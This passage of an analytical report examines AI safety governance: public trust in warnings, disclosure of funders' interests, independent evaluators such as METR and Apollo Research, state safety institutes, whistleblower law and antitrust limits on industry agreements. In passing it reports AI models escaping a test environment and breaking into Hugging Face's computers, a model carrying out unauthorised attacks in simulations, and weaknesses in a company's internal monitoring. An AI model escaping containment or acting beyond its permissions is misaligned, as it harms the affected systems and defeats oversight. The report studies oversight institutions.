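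In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computers. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Possibilities that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real. Other people can check an account of something that happened, so its credibility depends less on the speaker's motives than a prediction's does.

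Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction, so this was not a controlled experiment. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country. Neither script included a warning from university scientists, so the comparison cannot show whether one would have done better than the executives' warning. But participants in the first round supported specific measures, such as government testing and incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so safety campaigners may not need the public to believe their most alarming claims.

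### Warnings or undelivered benefits

During their dispute in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker also blamed Amodei for turning Americans against AI and asked him to present it more positively. According to Kahn, Amodei denied that warnings from him or other leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

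Opinion polls do not settle the argument. According to Pew figures in The Manila Times (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT came out and prominent warnings of extinction reached the news between those dates, so either could have caused the rise, but neither explains the original 37%.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes fear of AI as largely an American phenomenon, citing a Stanford report that found over 80% of people in China are optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Baker could point to this gap, since American executives' warnings presumably reach Americans most. But the Stanford report also found more trust in AI across developing countries, where people may expect to gain more from it, and that would fit Amodei's explanation just as well.

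Other evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe are not the main cause. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction was probably the most widely noticed warning, yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest. To win over its focus groups, Engagious used present-day worries about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. Executives' warnings could still matter if they add to some of these worries, for instance by predicting mass unemployment.

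Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This supports Amodei's claim that the public is waiting for results, and suggests that the more positive message Baker wants would achieve little. But Amodei's explanation is incomplete, because some people distrust AI companies for harm they believe the companies are already doing, such as raising electricity bills or making chatbots that are unsafe for children. New benefits such as a cure for cancer would not fix those problems, so they would not necessarily change these people's minds.

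Both men have an interest in having their own explanation believed. Baker invests in technology and wants people to welcome it, while Amodei has reason to deny that his warnings hurt his industry. Amodei's admission that companies have failed to deliver is more credible than his denial, because it goes against his interest.

Baker's complaint also concerns trust in AI rather than trust in the people who warn about it. Someone who becomes wary of AI after hearing Amodei's warning has believed him, so public fear of AI can rise without any loss of trust in those people. A researcher could test whether warnings reduce trust in the speaker by showing several groups the same warning, attributed to a different speaker for each group, and then asking separate questions about how much they trust AI, AI companies and safety researchers. Repeating the questions a few months later would show whether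 any loss of trust lasted.

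## Which institutions can keep safety findings independent

People trust a warning less when they suspect the speaker gains from it, but they usually have to guess what the gain is. Researchers can remove the guesswork by disclosing their interests. Other arrangements change who pays for a finding or who can stop its publication, though each gives some other interest a chance to influence the findings.

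### Disclosing interests

In July 2026 the think tank RAND published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft and attack. It includes an unusually frank disclosure of its authors' commercial interests. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier companies and governments, and two of those three founded the company and own part of it. According to the agenda, several of its recommendations, such as new protocols for auditing AI companies, "could, if adopted, expand the market" for Irregular's services. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda recommends more oversight of agents.

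Readers can check this statement against the paper's rankings. More than 20 leaders and experts helped rank the priorities, and five of the top ten match the business of Irregular, one of the two companies. A security company will naturally sell what experts think is important, so this overlap does not show bias. However, Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking, so their interests could have affected the result before the ranking began.

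RAND printed the statement and also gave the full text to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the recommendations. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the advice. This is better than leaving the problem to readers, because few have the time or knowledge to reanalyse a workshop.

Disclosure also depends on what people think is worth disclosing. The title page names Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that employs a fifth author, but the statement does not discuss it.

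Some non-profits disclose their income in detail. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. The list includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, reports on its *Financial Transparency* page that OpenAI gave it free use of ChatGPT and a coding tool worth about $120,000.

Readers can use these donor lists to see whom each organisation might not want to offend, but publishing the lists doesn't weaken its reason to avoid offending them. Readers must also decide how much to discount what the organisation publishes. In the earlier example of a campaigner who gains from alarm, the right discount depended on how often she gave false warnings, which a donor list doesn't show.

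### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests AI systems or examines the developer's safety practices. The best known is METR, which accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can evidently grow without company money. But METR uses a great deal of free access to the companies' models.

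The companies also decide what METR can see. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, some earlier agreements required it to submit its reports for approval, but this time the companies only received a draft a week before publication. They could still remove confidential details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

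Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without public notice. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any companies withdrew besides the four named ones that stayed. Drug companies cause the same problem when they leave trials unpublished.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the terms of its work with them and some of its later judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Companies do want METR's approval, because an outsider's approval is more credible than their own, but they can release a model without it.

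Even so, METR has criticised a company in public and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR published reviews of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. A recommendation that a company withdraw its main product would be a harder test of this tolerance.

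METR's work with OpenAI in 2026 shows how much outside scrutiny a company may allow and how much control it keeps. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. In October METR published a separate report on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

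Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information during the break-in investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with groups like METR. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data.

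Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite view on payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally charges the organisations it works for a market rate. Its fee cannot depend on the outcome, it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it. These rules stop a company from buying a particular result, but an evaluator may still hope for repeat business from a satisfied customer.

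The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because METR also needs companies to invite it back. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters who chooses the evaluator, as well as who pays it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal level of pollution as legal, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment made all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

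On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that give California some control over who audits AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. A register can keep out incompetent auditors, but if companies can choose any auditor on it, the auditors will still compete to please them. The audits also check compliance with state law, so they may reveal little about dangers the law does not cover.

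### State institutes

A government can fund safety testing without company money, but its own priorities then influence the testing. The UK set up the first state institute for this work and in early 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. According to the OECD, the change widened the institute's remit to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. The government also narrowed the remit, saying the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

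Since its renaming, the institute (AISI) has still published findings that companies would dislike. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also risked its own reputation by publishing an account of a failure in its testing, in which some models acted on real websites. According to Eastern Eye, the institute suspended some of its tests and admitted that it should have supervised the models' internet access more closely.

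However, the British institute depends on permission too. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A few weeks later, the American order against Anthropic shut foreign testers out of the company's newest models. The institute is also part of a government department, so a minister could narrow its work or stop it from publishing.

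That has already happened to some extent in the United States. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It asked the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also asked the centre to assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. CAISI produced the unflattering comparison of a DeepSeek model with American ones that Anthropic cited in its case for chip controls. Its figures may well be right, but Chinese readers have an obvious reason to doubt an agency with those instructions.

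In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November it still had no permanent head, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its tests may still help officials, but nobody outside the government can check them, and the White House can withhold results it dislikes.

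The centre is also small. The Star reports that it will receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British institute is backed by £360 million, or about $480 million. The British figure probably covers several years, but even spread over ten, it would give the institute nearly five times as much to spend each year.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has a different role, which is to represent China in international talks and advise the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and research groups within the industry ministry. As of mid-2025, the association did not test models itself, but some of its members did. They checked for outputs that harm China's image as well as for advice on making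 dangerous chemicals.

The association's leaders say they have the Chinese government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear, and the association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. This ambiguity can be useful because the association's scientists can discuss a proposal with foreign colleagues without committing the government to it. But foreign governments that want to know how dangerous a Chinese model is will have to ask one of the association's members or test the model themselves.

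### Public and pooled funding for research

Governments can also pay researchers outside government. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that they should, because companies are unlikely to prioritize safety research on their own. Public money is most useful for subjects that both companies and donors neglect, such as misinformation.

Researchers need computing power as well as salaries, and those who cannot get it elsewhere have to ask a company. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, reports that a new centre at the US National Science Foundation aims to give more researchers access. The centre serves AI research in general, though, so some of the work will make models more capable rather than safer.

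Public funding does not guarantee independence from politics. A minister can cut a programme after an election. Officials can also steer scientists without changing any results, as shown by the US standards agency's instruction to remove "AI safety" from its partners' list of skills. Multi-year grants awarded by a panel of scientists would make such interference harder.

A pooled fund takes money from several sources and lets one body choose the projects. One example is the British institute's research fund, which frontier companies help to pay for. If the institute alone chooses the projects, no company can reward a particular scientist for a convenient result. But companies that contribute voluntarily can stop, and the people who run the fund will know which projects might annoy them. A compulsory levy on frontier companies would solve that problem, though they would probably want a say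 in how to spend the money.

### Protecting people who speak up

Auditors can easily miss what a company does not show them, so outsiders sometimes have to rely on its employees. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. SB 53, the 2025 California law on large developers, protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report activities by their employer that they have good reason to believe could cause a catastrophe, even if those activities are legal. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally.

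The law protects only some employees and some kinds of disclosure. Someone in sales might learn of a danger but not be covered, and staff are not protected if they report to journalists or independent evaluators. The exclusion of evaluators matters because one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator.

To see what protection might achieve, return to the example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and the employee who feared for her job. Suppose a law makes her twice as likely to report a real danger but also raises her false alarms from 2% to 5% of the safe models:

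| | Dangers reported | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Danger if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 40 | 18 | 69% | 6% |
| With protection | 80 | 45 | 64% | 2% |

Each warning becomes slightly less convincing because she risks less by speaking up, but twice as many dangers come to light and her silence is more reassuring. These rates are invented. A law that also protected careless accusations could raise the number of false alarms much further, which is a reason to keep SB 53's requirement that staff have good grounds for their belief.

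Outside researchers need protection from the companies whose models they test. Terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who looks for flaws could lose her account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. It also suggests that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, so that companies don't choose who evaluates them.

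### Agreements between competitors

Rival companies could also agree on common safety measures, which would reduce the pressure on each to cut corners. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors who agree to offer less usually harm their customers.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that a deal to develop AI more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

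The subscribers complain that the companies have tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." They do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for rules or an exemption. On that reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay in November would be lawful if the company made the decision alone, while a shared limit on perplexity could be illegal. The suit's weak point is its evidence. Several executives who praise the same idea on social media have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and companies often respond to each other in public without breaking the law.

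Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote in the essay that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption. Both could be right about different kinds of cooperation. Two companies can warn each other about a new way to misuse their models without depriving customers of anything, but they may be depriving customers of something if they agree to postpone their next models.

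An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who worries about AI, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. President Trump has also rejected the calls for regulation. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

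Guidance would tell companies in advance which kinds of cooperation regulators expect to challenge. It is easier to correct than an exemption, and it makes it harder for companies to discuss prices or keep out new competitors while claiming to discuss safety. But it would not bind private customers, who can bring antitrust suits, as these subscribers did. A court might give weight to the guidance, but a company that mainly fears such suits would get more protection from a waiver. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other.

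### How the arrangements compare

The table sets these arrangements against the four separations. The entries are rough, and several depend on who holds office.

| Arrangement | Findings kept apart from policy advice | Free of company money | Free of party politics | Free of national rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No, but reveals it | No | No |
| METR | No, it also gives advice | Yes, apart from free model access | Yes | Mostly |
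| Apollo Research | No, it also gives advice | No | Yes | Mostly |
| UK institute | Mostly | Mostly | If ministers allow it | Partly |
| US centre | Publishes little | Mostly | No | No |
| China's association | No, it advises the government | Unclear | No | No |
| Public research grants | Yes | Unless companies contribute | If officials allow it | If officials allow it |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No, but weakens employers' control | Mostly | No |
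| Agreements between companies | No | No | Mostly | Only if Chinese companies join |

METR and the British institute have the best records on publishing unwelcome findings, but companies can refuse to work with either. Companies could not refuse to work with the federal investigator that the experts in Common Dreams want, but it might share CAISI's weakness, because whoever appointed its head could influence which incidents it examined.

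Congress tried to protect the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, from political pressure by giving its five members fixed terms and allowing no more than three from one party. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member whose term had not ended, so even this design gives investigators only limited protection from the government that appoints them.
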